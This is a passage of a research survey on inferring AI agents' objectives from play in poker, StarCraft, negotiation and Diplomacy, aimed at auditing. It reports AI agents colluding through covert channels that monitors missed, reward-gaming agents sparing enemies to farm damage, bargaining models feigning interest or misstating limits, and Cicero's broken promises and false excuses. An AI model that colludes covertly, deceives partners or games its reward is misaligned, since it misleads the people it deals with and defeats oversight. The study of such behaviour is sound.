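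Mazrooei's thesis also describes failures. In another experiment, the weak programs could distinguish only good cards from bad. The weak colluders still had the colluding objective but played too poorly to profit from it, and none of five scores identified them. A poor reference policy can also hide strong colluders. When the reference policy had every player always call, four of the five scores ranked a pair made up of one colluder and an honest player above the colluding pair.

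An observer who looks only at winnings can mistake skill for collusion. The strong colluders won the most of any pair when they played together, but an innocent pair of strong players ranked third, well ahead of the weak colluders in eleventh place. Two good players in a weak field both take money from the player in the third seat, much as partners would.

Luck can hide collusion even among equally skilled players. In the thesis, the standard deviation of one player's result per hand is roughly 2,700 thousandths of a big blind. Over 1,000 hands, chance alone can move a pair's combined average by about 167 thousandths either way, three times the colluders' gain of 53. It takes around 10,000 hands for a gain that size to stand out, and more if the observer is comparing dozens of pairs. The collusion table removes the direct effect of the deal, but it still needs a lot of data. Both colluding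 pairs stood out when Mazrooei and colleagues cut each match to 100,000 hands, but each pair met 12 different third players, so its score still rested on 1.2 million hands, which AI agents can play but few people ever will with the same partner.

### Looking for coordination instead of profit

A reference policy isn't needed for the method that Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) propose in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*. They use mutual information, which measures how much one player's action tells an observer about another's:

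$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The mutual information between two players' moves is zero when they act independently. Suppose two partners in a three-player version of rock-paper-scissors secretly agree to throw the same random shape each round. Each partner's moves look random on their own, but the mutual information between them is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Bonjour and colleagues report that the measure detects different degrees of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and that an extended version works in poker.

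In principle, this could expose colluders who coordinate but fail to profit, whom the collusion table missed. But honest poker players' actions are also related, because they see the same public cards and a raise by one makes others more likely to fold. An observer therefore needs to know how much mutual information honest play produces in the same situations. Mutual information also doesn't show who benefits, so two rivals who always raise each other can score as high as two partners. Small samples inflate the estimate too. After 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors between independent players, it averages about 0.03 bits instead of zero.

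Language models can coordinate through messages as well as moves. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), models in a card game shared their hands through a secret channel, which counts as cheating under Mazrooei's definition. About 12% of their messages coordinated bluffs. Partners can also hide signals in a public conversation. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) instructs a blackjack player to follow a secret betting scheme based on a card-counting partner's messages in the table chat. The player must chat like a normal gambler and avoid words such as "signal" and "count".

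Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, tests for a code by rewording a message without changing its meaning. If the partner then acts differently but an outsider in the same position doesn't, the wording probably carried a signal. In a simulated market, when two sellers used a code, the difference between partner and outsider was 0.59 out of a maximum of 1. It was close to zero when they didn't. A monitor that read only the speaker's messages reported no collusion in any market, with or without a code. The rewording test found nothing when the sellers shared a reward and sent only neutral messages. Mazrooei's colluders also had a shared interest and sent no messages at all, so only their bets could reveal the collusion.

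## Working from StarCraft and combat-game records

StarCraft is a war game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies simultaneously rather than in turns. Research uses both *Brood War* (1998) and its sequel, StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a game of StarCraft II as thousands of actions over about ten minutes, with roughly 10<sup>26</sup> possible choices at each step, whereas a poker hand involves only a handful of decisions. The official payoff is only a win, a draw or a loss at the end, while a poker hand ends with a chip count. A "fog of war" hides enemy units that are out of sight of the player's own units.

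In Kuhn poker, an observer can calculate how likely each move is under a candidate objective with a few lines of arithmetic, but in StarCraft this might require training a separate agent for every candidate. DeepMind spent 44 days training AlphaStar, the StarCraft program that Vinyals and colleagues describe. *STARDATA* (2017), a collection of Brood War games, suggests using its data for inverse reinforcement learning but warns that the hidden information and the huge number of situations and actions make this difficult.

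The thousands of moves also contain less evidence than an observer might expect from their number. Once a player decides to attack early, it needs hundreds of clicks to carry out the attack, and most would be the same whatever its reason for attacking. An observer who counts every click as separate evidence about that reason will become far too confident.

### Goals, strategies and tactics

Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021) divide planning into four levels in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*. A goal is what a side wants to accomplish, such as winning a battle. An objective, in their narrower sense of the word, is a measurable test of success, such as securing a target or keeping casualties low. A strategy is a plan for meeting the objective, such as attacking aggressively, and tactics are the individual actions that carry it out. They assume that both sides want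 to win and can see each other's tactics, which leaves the objective and strategy to infer.

The same strategy can serve different goals. A player that sends its army to kill the enemy's workers may be trying to win by ruining the enemy's economy, or it may value kills for themselves. An observer who recognises the strategy can prepare a defence, but won't know whether the player would stop attacking once the attack no longer helped it win.

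Most published work infers strategies or future moves, even when its terms suggest that it infers objectives. *Scaling RL to Long Videos* (2025) includes a StarCraft II question under the heading "Goal and Purpose", but the answer choices are mostly strategies, such as harassing the enemy with aircraft. In *RTSGameBench* (2026), opponent modelling means working out the enemy's forces, defences and likely response. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) infers an opponent's "spatial intent" instead of its reward.

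*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) reviews how recent methods represent an opponent's intent. Most use the opponent's next actions, its observations or the future state of the game. The paper's own method adds the future rewards of the agent doing the modelling. A few earlier methods infer goals, but only from a fixed list. Modelling the opponent's behaviour makes sense for a player in an ordinary match, who can assume the opponent wants to win, but an auditor can't assume that about the agent being audited.

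### Reading strategies through the fog

Hostetler, Dereszynski and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games*, studied 509 Brood War games between Terran and Protoss, two of the game's three races. They tried to infer what the Protoss player was building from the Terran player's point of view. Their model divides the opening into 30-second steps, and at each step the opponent is in one of 30 hidden strategy states. The model learns these states from past games, and each state makes some units more likely to appear than others.

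A separate part of the model estimates how likely the Terran player is to see a unit that exists. If $E$ is the share of the opponent's two main building areas that the player has seen, and μ is the average chance of spotting a given type of unit, then

$$\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = a_0 + a_1 E$$

Not seeing a building is stronger evidence that it doesn't exist when the search was thorough. The model fits $a_0$ and $a_1$ separately for each type. When the building existed, players spotted a Robotics Facility 37% of the time but a Robotics Support Bay only 18% of the time. If an observer starts with even odds that each exists, failing to see it lowers the probability to about 39% for the Facility and 45% for the Support Bay.

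One game shows how much a single sighting can matter. The Protoss player was preparing to fly a Reaver, a powerful unit, behind enemy lines to kill workers. About three minutes in, the Terran player saw a Robotics Facility, and the model favoured an Observatory, the usual next building. At about five minutes, the Terran player saw a Support Bay, whose only use is to make Reavers possible. The probability the model gave to a Reaver rose considerably, and one appeared about half a minute later. Hostetler and colleagues chose this game partly because the scouting was unusually good.

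Players also reveal a lot through their regular habits. Synnaeve and Bessière (2011), in *A Bayesian Model for Plan Recognition in RTS Games applied to StarCraft*, used 8,806 games between skilled humans to learn when players usually have each set of buildings. Their rule is

$$P(\text{buildings} \mid \text{time, sightings}) \propto P(\text{buildings}) \times P(\text{time} \mid \text{buildings}) \times [\text{1 if possible, 0 if not}]$$

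A set of buildings is possible if it includes every building the player has seen. With complete sightings, the model's best guess differed from the truth by 0.54 buildings on average. When Synnaeve and Bessière removed 80% of the sightings at random, the average error rose only to 1.13. An opponent that deliberately hid its most revealing buildings would probably cause larger errors than random gaps, as would an AI agent that didn't keep to human timings.

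A bot can also handle hidden information well without benefiting much from explicit predictions. Gehring, Ju and colleagues (2018), in *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft*, trained a Brood War bot to switch among 25 build orders, which are plans for what to construct and when. Switching raised its win rate against the bots it had trained with from 79% to about 88%. Also training it to predict the enemy's hidden units made no clear difference to its final results.

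A replay can show both sides in full, including what the agent couldn't see during the game. An agent that leaves its base undefended may be reckless, or it may not have seen the enemy army coming. To judge the choice fairly, an observer has to reconstruct what the agent could see at the time.

### Learning rewards from simulated combat

Rucker and colleagues applied IRL to battles from a combat simulator, not to StarCraft. In each of 36 battles, 12 red soldiers fought 11 blue ones on flat, open ground. The simulator's own AI controlled the soldiers, but the researchers nudged each force towards a scripted strategy. Red assaulted in every battle, while blue assaulted in 12, flanked in 13 and fell back in 11. The researchers recorded each soldier's position, side and health every three seconds.

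They described a soldier's situation by six features: the distances to the nearest and farthest living enemies, the distances to the nearest and farthest living comrades, and the smallest and largest values of a measure of the angles between the two forces. From these, they calculated how similar any two situations were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then works as follows:

1. Measure how similar each situation $s$ is to those in blue's record. Call this $\mu_E(s)$.
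2. Measure how similar it is to the situations that the policies found so far lead to. Call this $\bar\mu(s)$.
3. Set the reward to $R(s) = \mu_E(s) - \bar\mu(s)$, which favours situations that are more typical of blue's record than of those policies.
4. Train a new policy on this reward and return to step 2, stopping when the policies together match the record closely enough. Keep the reward whose own policy comes closest to the record.

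To train a policy, Rucker and colleagues controlled one blue soldier, who could stay still or step in any of eight directions. Everyone else replayed their recorded movements, so the enemy never reacted to anything the soldier did differently.

They then trained a classifier to name blue's strategy, testing it on each battle after training it on the other 35. It was right 72% of the time when it used the learned rewards and 61% when it used raw behaviour, meaning the similarity measurements from step 1. Always guessing "flank" would have been right 36% of the time, so both inputs contained information about the strategy. But the learned rewards gave only four more correct answers than raw behaviour (26 against 22), a difference that could easily be luck.

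Rucker and colleagues also had a program sort the battles into three groups without seeing the strategy labels. Sorting by raw behaviour showed little pattern. When the program used the learned rewards instead, one group contained nine of the 11 fallbacks and another contained 20 of the 25 assaults and flanks. The remaining seven battles, which included all three strategies, were the ones in which the forces had started very close together. Soldiers in those battles often died before they could carry out any plan. In the other 29, the grouping separated fallbacks from the rest perfectly but didn't separate assaults from flanks.

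Because Rucker and colleagues knew which script blue was following, they could show that the learned rewards carried information about it. But they couldn't check whether the rewards were correct, because the scripts came with no reward function to compare them with. A reward for keeping away from red might mean that a soldier wants to survive or that it's luring red into a trap. The experiment also assumed that blue wanted to win every battle, so it couldn't show whether the method would detect a force that was trying to lose.

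A more demanding test would train agents on different known rewards and have an observer work out which reward each agent had. It would also check the inferred rewards against new opponents, since red always used the same strategy here.

### Could anyone have read AlphaStar's training from its play?

AlphaStar, which ranked above 99.8% of active human players in 2019, would suit such a test because Vinyals and colleagues published how they trained it. Its agents received 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its main agents also received rewards for following a strategy drawn at random from human games. One of these rewards measured how closely an agent's build order matched the human's first 20 buildings and units. Another measured how closely the agent's units, buildings and upgrades over the whole game matched the human's. Each was active a quarter of the time. A separate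 penalty kept the agents' choices close to those of a network trained to imitate people.

Suppose a main agent opens with a familiar human build order. It may do so because the build order wins games, because training rewarded copying it, or out of habit from imitating people. Skilled players' openings are usually good, so all three explanations predict much the same moves. Their predictions differ when the agent discovers that its opening is about to fail. An agent that cares only about winning should change its plan, whereas one that values the build order for its own sake might continue. Habit could also make an agent continue, so continuing wouldn't prove that it values the build order. The reward for copying can change which moves are best because, unlike a potential-shaping reward, it isn't offset later.

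AlphaStar's training league also contained "exploiters". Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses across the whole league. Their results against many opponents would probably have shown that they were specialists. Vinyals and colleagues found about 3 million sets of three players, each including at least one exploiter, in which A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A. They found only about 200 such sets among the main agents alone. But an exploiter that loses to an unfamiliar opponent may want to win as much as a main agent does and not know how, so its results show which opponents it can beat but not whether it cares about beating the others.

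No one seems to have published an attempt to use AlphaStar's play to tell these training objectives apart. The replays released with the paper come from online games, where only main agents played and they were not given a human strategy to follow. A researcher would therefore need records from the training league to study the exploiters or the effect of the rewards for copying human strategies.

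### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

In some smaller battles, the play did reveal the training reward. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents StarCraft II battles in which a separate learning agent controls each allied unit and a hand-written script controls the enemy. The aim is to win as often as possible, but the default training reward gives points for damage and kills as well as a bonus for winning. Protoss units have shields that recover when nobody attacks them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that some agents left these units alive, waited for their shields to recover and then damaged them again.

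Repeatedly sparing an enemy it could kill makes much more sense for a team that wants to deal damage than for one that wants to win. Clumsiness is also an unlikely explanation, because the cycle repeats. However, the researchers already knew that the reward included damage, so their task was much easier than that of an observer who had to think of that possibility.

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, used the same challenge to infer a reward during play. Their method has two nested steps. In the inner step, a learner plays alongside another agent, called the expert, and adjusts its estimate of the expert's reward to make the expert's observed moves more probable. In the outer step, the learner uses that estimate to improve its own play.

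In the StarCraft test, two allied agents fought one stronger enemy. Mao and colleagues couldn't infer the enemy's reward because the software didn't expose the enemy's states or actions, so they made one of the allies the expert instead. This meant the learner was inferring the reward of a partner that had the same reward as it did. Their method earned an average of 18.87 points, close to the 19.01 earned by agents that knew the rewards. A simpler method, which assumed that the partner's reward was the same as the learner's, earned 18.94.

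This test therefore can't show that the method detects a different objective. Mao and colleagues also tried a simulated game in which an adversary must find a target that two cooperating agents know and try to protect. The adversary earned −19.5 points under their method and −18.9 when all the rewards were known, compared with −13.1 when the learner assumed a shared reward. Their method came much closer to the play produced by the true rewards, but an observer can predict play well with the wrong payoffs, as in the simulated zero-sum games of Liao and colleagues.

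## Working from offers in bargaining

An observer sees far fewer moves in a negotiation than in a game of StarCraft, but each offer specifies a complete outcome that the agent is proposing to accept. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020) describe the usual set-up in *The current state of automated negotiation theory*. Two agents take turns, and each can accept the last offer, make another or walk away. An issue is one matter to settle, such as the price or the delivery date, and an offer picks a value for every issue. An agent's reservation value is the worst deal it would still prefer to no deal.

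### The additive model

Most research assumes that an agent's utility is a weighted sum over the issues, much like the sum of chips, hands and folds used earlier for the poker program. If offer $b$ gives issue $i$ the value $x_i$, then

$$U(b) = \sum_i w_i\, e_i(x_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $e_i$ scores the possible values of an issue from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and $w_i$ is how much the issue matters. A seller with weights of 0.7 on price and 0.3 on delivery date gets 0.7 from a deal with its best price and worst date, and 0.3 from the reverse.

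Negotiators usually care about the issues to different degrees, so, unlike players in a zero-sum game, they can both gain if each gives way on what matters less to it. A seller that accepts a later date to keep its price therefore gives some evidence of the relative weights it places on price and date. A seller that hides its priorities completely will miss deals that suit both sides, whereas the seeker in hide-and-seek had to randomise in a way that hid its preference.

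An observer can't tell from the weights whether the agent also cares about the other side. Suppose the buyer's utility is a weighted sum over the same issues, and the seller wants the buyer to do badly. The seller then maximises its own utility minus some multiple of the buyer's, which is also a weighted sum over those issues. An observer who recovers those weights perfectly will see that the seller puts a lot of weight on whatever the buyer cares about. The observer could detect spite only by knowing from another source what the issues were worth to the seller. The model also leaves out interactions between issues, as when a buyer wants a long warranty only if the car is used.

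### Counting what an agent keeps fixed

The frequency method assumes that an agent gives way last on what matters most to it. Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix (2017), in *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation*, set out the classic version, which comes from a negotiating agent named HardHeaded:

1. Start with equal weights, such as 0.25 each for four issues.
2. Compare each new offer with the agent's previous one. Raise the weight of every issue whose value stayed the same, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
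3. Score each value by how often it has appeared, relative to the most common value for that issue. If a laptop buyer has asked for a Dell 20 times, a Mac 15 times and an HP 10 times, the scores are 1, 0.75 and 0.5.

A simpler version, from an agent named Smith, replaces the first two steps. It takes the share of offers that contain an issue's most common value and uses that as the issue's weight, before rescaling. Suppose a seller makes ten offers. It asks for its best price in nine of them and its best delivery date in four, and no other date comes up more than twice. The shares are 0.9 and 0.4, so the weights are

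$$w_{\text{price}} = \frac{0.9}{0.9+0.4} \approx 0.69, \qquad w_{\text{date}} = \frac{0.4}{0.9+0.4} \approx 0.31$$

The observer can now estimate what other offers are worth to the seller. An offer with the best price and a date that appeared twice scores 0.69 + 0.31 × 2/4, or about 0.85. An offer with the best date and a price that appeared once scores 0.31 + 0.69 × 1/9, or about 0.38.

Repeated offers distort the estimate. If the seller's opening offer had its best price and best date, and the seller now repeats that offer 90 times, the shares become 0.99 and 0.94 and the weights become 0.51 and 0.49. The seller now appears to value the two issues almost equally, only because it repeated itself. Tunalı and colleagues found the same drift towards equal weights in the classic version. Many strong negotiating agents repeat offers to avoid revealing information. The method also ignores the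 size of a concession. A seller that cuts its price by one cent in every offer never repeats a price, so its share for price is only 0.1, although its price has hardly changed.

To reduce these errors, Tunalı and colleagues compare blocks of offers instead of successive pairs. They raise an issue's weight only when the agent seems to have conceded on some other issue, and they make smaller adjustments as the deadline approaches. They tested this method and the classic one in 3,200 simulated negotiations on eight subjects, against five opponents, and measured how well the estimated ranking of issues matched the true one (1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation). Depending on the subject, the classic method averaged between 0.21 and 0.59, and the new one between 0.35 and 0.96.

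The classic version was much better at estimating the value of whole offers than at ranking issues. Against IAmHaggler2011, an agent that often repeats its offers, its estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with the true values, while its ranking of issues scored only 0.32. The estimates may be enough for a negotiator looking for an acceptable deal, but an auditor who wants to know what the agent cares about needs the ranking.

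Frequency methods are still competitive. Tunalı and colleagues cite comparisons in which frequency methods tended to beat more complex Bayesian models, partly by assuming less about how the other side behaves. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes an agent that used a frequency method and came second in a 2022 negotiation competition, 0.001 points behind the winner.

### Fitting a pattern of concession

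Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, score complete candidate preferences by how well they fit the pace at which a negotiator might concede:

1. List every possible ranking of the $n$ issues and turn each ranking into weights. An issue that is $r$-th from the bottom gets $w = 2r/(n(n+1))$, so four issues get 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.
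2. For each issue, list some possible shapes for $e_i$: rising, falling, or peaking at a value in between. A candidate $h$ combines one ranking with one shape per issue.
3. Assume a pace of concession. Hindriks and Tykhonov suppose that the agent opens with its ideal deal and gives up 0.05 of utility per round, so that its offer in round $t$ should be worth $u'(t) = 1 - 0.05t$ to it.
4. Make an offer more probable under a candidate the closer its value comes to that target:

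$$P(b_t \mid h) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\left(U(b_t \mid h) - u'(t)\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

5. Update the probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule, as with any other list of objectives.

σ represents how closely the observer expects the agent to keep to the assumed pace. The opening offer carries no information about the weights, because an ideal deal is worth 1 under every ranking.

With two issues, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose in round 4, when the target is 0.8, the seller asks for its best price and a date halfway between its best and worst. That offer is worth 0.83 to a seller that ranks price first and 0.67 to one that ranks the date first. If σ is 0.1, the offer is about 2.3 times as probable under the price-first ranking. But if the observer assumes the seller concedes 0.1 per round, the target is 0.6, and the same offer is about 12 times as probable under the date-first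 ranking. The conclusion depends on the assumed pace of concession, much as it depended on η in the logit response.

Hindriks and Tykhonov acknowledge that several candidates can fit a sequence of offers almost equally well. They also note that a negotiation typically lasts only about 5 to 30 moves, so there may be little data to choose between them. The number of candidates grows very fast with the number of issues. Ten issues have about 3.6 million rankings, even before counting the shapes. For large negotiations, Hindriks and Tykhonov estimate each issue separately.

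Hindriks and Tykhonov tested their method by the quality of the deals it reached. In a negotiation with 810,000 possible outcomes, an agent using the method scored 0.83 and its partner 0.76, while an agent with no model of its partner scored 0.64 and its partner 0.56. They left comparing the learned preferences with the true ones for later work, so these results show that the method was useful but not how accurately it learned preferences.

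An observer could try to learn the pace of concession from the record instead of assuming it. Li, Murukannaiah and Jonker (2021), in *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies*, trained neural networks to tell which of ten strategies an agent was using, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. When the agent's preferences came from a set that the network had seen in training, accuracy averaged 92% after 100 rounds. It was only 67% after 80 rounds, probably because tough negotiators make their most informative concessions just before the deadline.

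Accuracy fell when the agent had preferences that were new to the network. After 100 rounds, it ranged from 34% to 89%, depending on the subject of the negotiation and how far the two sides' interests conflicted. When Li and colleagues trained a network on one subject and tested it on another, accuracy ranged from 40% to 72%. A drop is to be expected, because an observer who doesn't know what an agent values can't be sure which of its offers are concessions. Estimating the agent's preferences requires a model of its strategy, which can't be recognised without knowing the preferences. This is a practical form of the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann raised about goals and planners.

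### Feigned interest

Both estimators treat an agent's insistence on an item as evidence that it wants the item. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deal or No Deal?* that trained negotiation models can insist on items they don't want. In their game, two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls) through written conversation. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Lewis and colleagues first trained a model to imitate 5,808 human conversations, then used reinforcement learning to train it to score more points. They also had it plan ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible message.

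One game had four books, two hats and a ball. The hats were worth 5 points each to the model, and the books and the ball were worth nothing. It first offered its human partner the ball in return for everything else. When the partner refused, it said it needed the hats and the partner could have the rest. The partner agreed, and the model got all 10 points by appearing to concede four books that were worth nothing to it.

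Lewis and colleagues report many cases like this, though they don't say how often it happened. Nobody had designed the tactic. The people in the training conversations were generally honest, so imitation alone would seldom produce the tactic, but using it earns points. Like bluffing in poker, the feint is a way to pursue the official payoff and doesn't indicate a different objective.

The same tactic would make the estimate wrong for the seller with ten offers. Suppose the seller's true weights are 0.2 on price and 0.8 on the delivery date. It expects the buyer to refuse its best price, so it demands that price in the first nine offers while varying the date, then gives up that price in the tenth in exchange for its best date. Its best price still appears in nine of the ten offers and its best date in four, so the frequency method still returns 0.69 for price and 0.31 for the date. The tenth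 offer shows that the seller cares more about the date, but the method counts it the same as every other offer.

This seller took a risk, however, because the buyer could have accepted an offer with the best price and a bad date, leaving the seller with a deal worth as little as 0.2. The model that Lewis and colleagues trained took no such risk, because its first proposal would also have given it both hats. An agent loses nothing by demanding a worthless item along with what it wants. Its concessions are therefore better evidence of what it values than its demands, provided that the other side might accept. The model offered to give up the ball and then the books, neither of which was worth anything to it.

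Current language models also mislead when they bargain. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle over groceries, with a private price limit for each side. One of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also graded all the bargainers' honesty about those limits, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. When only one side knew both limits, its average grade was between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. One seller, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, could have gone as low as $1.29 but presented $1.95 as a fair price. Training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, only on its profits made it a stronger but less honest bargainer. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models claimed to have alternative deals that they had invented.

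### Adding what the bargainers say

Conversation can still help an observer when the parties are sincere. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method of Hindriks and Tykhonov to use statements as well as offers. A language model reduces each statement to a target and an attitude, such as "price" and "prefers". The method sets the probability that an agent expresses a preference for an issue equal to that issue's share of the total weight, and the update multiplies this by the probability of the offer.

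The test was a simulated dispute over building a sports facility, with six parties and five issues. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. One party estimated how the others scored each option, and the mean squared error was 159 with offers and statements, 189 with offers alone and 163 when a language model guessed the scores directly. Adding statements to offers therefore reduced the typical error (the square root of these figures) modestly, from about 13.7 points to 12.6. For the mayor, adding statements raised the mean squared error from 112 to 159.

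When all six parties used the combined method, they reached unanimous agreement in 62% of 500 trials, compared with 56% when they used offers alone. Deals that satisfied at least five parties, including the two with vetoes, were slightly less common with the combined method (89% against 92%).

Konishi and colleagues assume that statements are broadly truthful, which a lying agent could exploit. In their two-issue example, an agent says it prefers price with probability 2/3 if price ranks first and 1/3 if the date does, so the statement doubles the odds in favour of price. The method treats every statement as new evidence, so a seller that makes this claim in five rounds multiplies the odds by 32 without conceding anything. Konishi and colleagues suggest giving statements less weight when they conflict with the agent's offers.

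Even sincere offers may be a poor guide to a language model's assigned preferences. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave models private weights over ten terms of a car sale. The agreed price depended much more on the first price proposed than on those weights, so an observer who tried to infer the weights from the agreed price would mostly be measuring the opening bid.

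## Working from promises and orders in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, an observer can check players' promises against what everyone sees them do a few minutes later, whereas many statements in a bargaining record can't be checked.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. Everyone then simultaneously reveals their orders, one for each army or fleet. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including another player's. The powers start fairly evenly matched, so players need allies to get ahead, but no agreement is binding.

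An observer can compare each promise with the orders that follow it. If France tells England that its fleet will stay out of the English Channel and the fleet then moves there, France has broken its promise. Inferring France's objective from that broken promise is harder.

### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, was the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in the full game with conversation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, report that it averaged 25.8% of the score over 40 online games, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Its language model had learned from about 12.9 million messages in human games, but a separate planning system chose the moves and controlled what the language model wrote. Each turn went roughly as follows:

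1. Predict what every other player will do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. Choose the orders that do best against those predictions.
3. Pick the orders to request from a conversation partner. These are the best ones for Cicero among those the partner might plausibly give.
4. Write messages that fit both sets of orders.
5. Discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's prospects, for example by revealing an attack.
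6. Recalculate the plan after every message sent or received, and play the latest version when time runs out.

The predictions combined self-interest with human habit. If τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose orders $a$ after the same conversation, and Q(a) is what those orders are worth to the player, the basic rule is

$$P(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

This is the logit response with η = 1/λ, except that it also multiplies each option's weight by how often people choose it. Suppose people would keep a certain promise 90% of the time, and breaking it is worth one point more than keeping it. The rule then gives a 23% chance of betrayal when λ is 1 and an 86% chance when λ is 0.25.

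When choosing orders, Cicero also gave a small bonus to human-like ones, and its training penalised straying too far from human play. An earlier program that learned Diplomacy purely from self-play had done badly with people because it didn't follow the norms that human allies expect.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The team wrote on Reddit, under the name MetaAI_Official, that Cicero did not intentionally lie, but that it might change its mind and not follow through on what it had discussed. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert who worked on the project, told Vice that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie.

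Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined transcripts of Cicero's games and came to the opposite conclusion. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if any power moved there. When England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that the attack could go ahead. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero planned the betrayal before making the promise. They also found that Cicero agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, as Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first.

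The North Sea case is the hardest for Cicero's makers to explain. The order of the messages rules out a single change of plan, but Cicero recalculated its plan after every message, so it could have dropped the attack while talking to England and then returned to it. It could also have written a message that contradicted its plan. In a test, the filter for such messages caught only 65% of them.

Cicero may also have had no plan behind the promise. Its planning system chose orders only for the current turn, and a model that imitated people filled in the later ones. A promise about a later turn, or about what Cicero would do if someone else attacked, could therefore sound sincere without reflecting any decision. The planning system also didn't account for how a message might affect a relationship over several turns, which makes a long-term scheme less likely. The transcript doesn't show which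 of these happened, but a log of Cicero's plan at the time of each message would help.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and they don't require the system to have intentions. Cicero's makers deny only that it lied on purpose. Under Park and colleagues' definition, a pattern of sincere promises that Cicero later breaks could still count as deception.

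Cicero could also mislead people without stating a false plan. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, says in *AI Finds A Way* that Cicero went silent when it had decided to attack someone. Its candidate messages were honest about the attack, and the filter rejected all of them. He also says that after a move an ally wouldn't like, Cicero would often open the next round of talks by claiming it hadn't seen the ally's message in time. Players often accepted this excuse, which Zijlstra thinks Cicero learned from human games. Park and colleagues report that Cicero similarly explained a ten-minute outage by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Meta's main safeguard tied messages to planned moves, so it did little to prevent false statements about anything else.

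An observer can also treat silence as evidence. Suppose an ally attacks on 5% of turns, and goes silent before 60% of its attacks but on only 10% of other turns. Silence then multiplies the odds of an attack by six, which raises its probability from 5% to 24%.

### What a broken promise is evidence of

Everyone in this dispute knew that Cicero was built to win, and that objective explains both its alliances and its betrayals. A player trying to win cooperates while an ally is useful and attacks when the attack is worth more than the alliance. A broken promise therefore shows that the player changed or hid its plan, but doesn't by itself show a hidden objective. In later experiments with the game Werewolf, by contrast, researchers secretly change a player's objective.

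Suppose an observer suspects that a player enjoys betrayal for its own sake. A player that only wants to win might break a promise 50% of the time when doing so improves its chances of winning and 2% of the time when doing so hurts them. A player that enjoys betrayal might do so 60% and 40% of the time. Each betrayal that improves the player's chances then multiplies the odds in favour of the suspicion by only 1.2, while each one that hurts its chances multiplies those odds by 20. Promises that a player keeps to its own disadvantage can be just as informative. If Italy goes on protecting Austria long after it should have taken Austria's centres, Italy may care about Austria's result as well as its own, like the colluding poker players.

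The observer also has to know how scoring works. If the game stops at a turn limit, scores depend on how many centres each player holds. On the last turn, a player can take a centre from a loyal ally without fear of revenge, and a player who simply wants a higher score will do so.

Orders can mislead, as words can. Meta also built Diplodocus, a program that plays the version of Diplomacy without messages. Zijlstra describes a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which looked like an act of war. But then it repeatedly ordered its units to support his when this served no tactical purpose. He took this as an offer of friendship and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus launched a crippling attack. Both the friendly orders and the attack were consistent with wanting to win.

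### Turning messages into moves

Reading transcripts for striking examples doesn't show how often a player breaks its word. To measure this, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, trained a program to translate messages into the moves that a speaker says it will make. They counted a commitment as broken if the promised move was missing from the speaker's final orders:

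$$BC = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the promised move is not among the final orders} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

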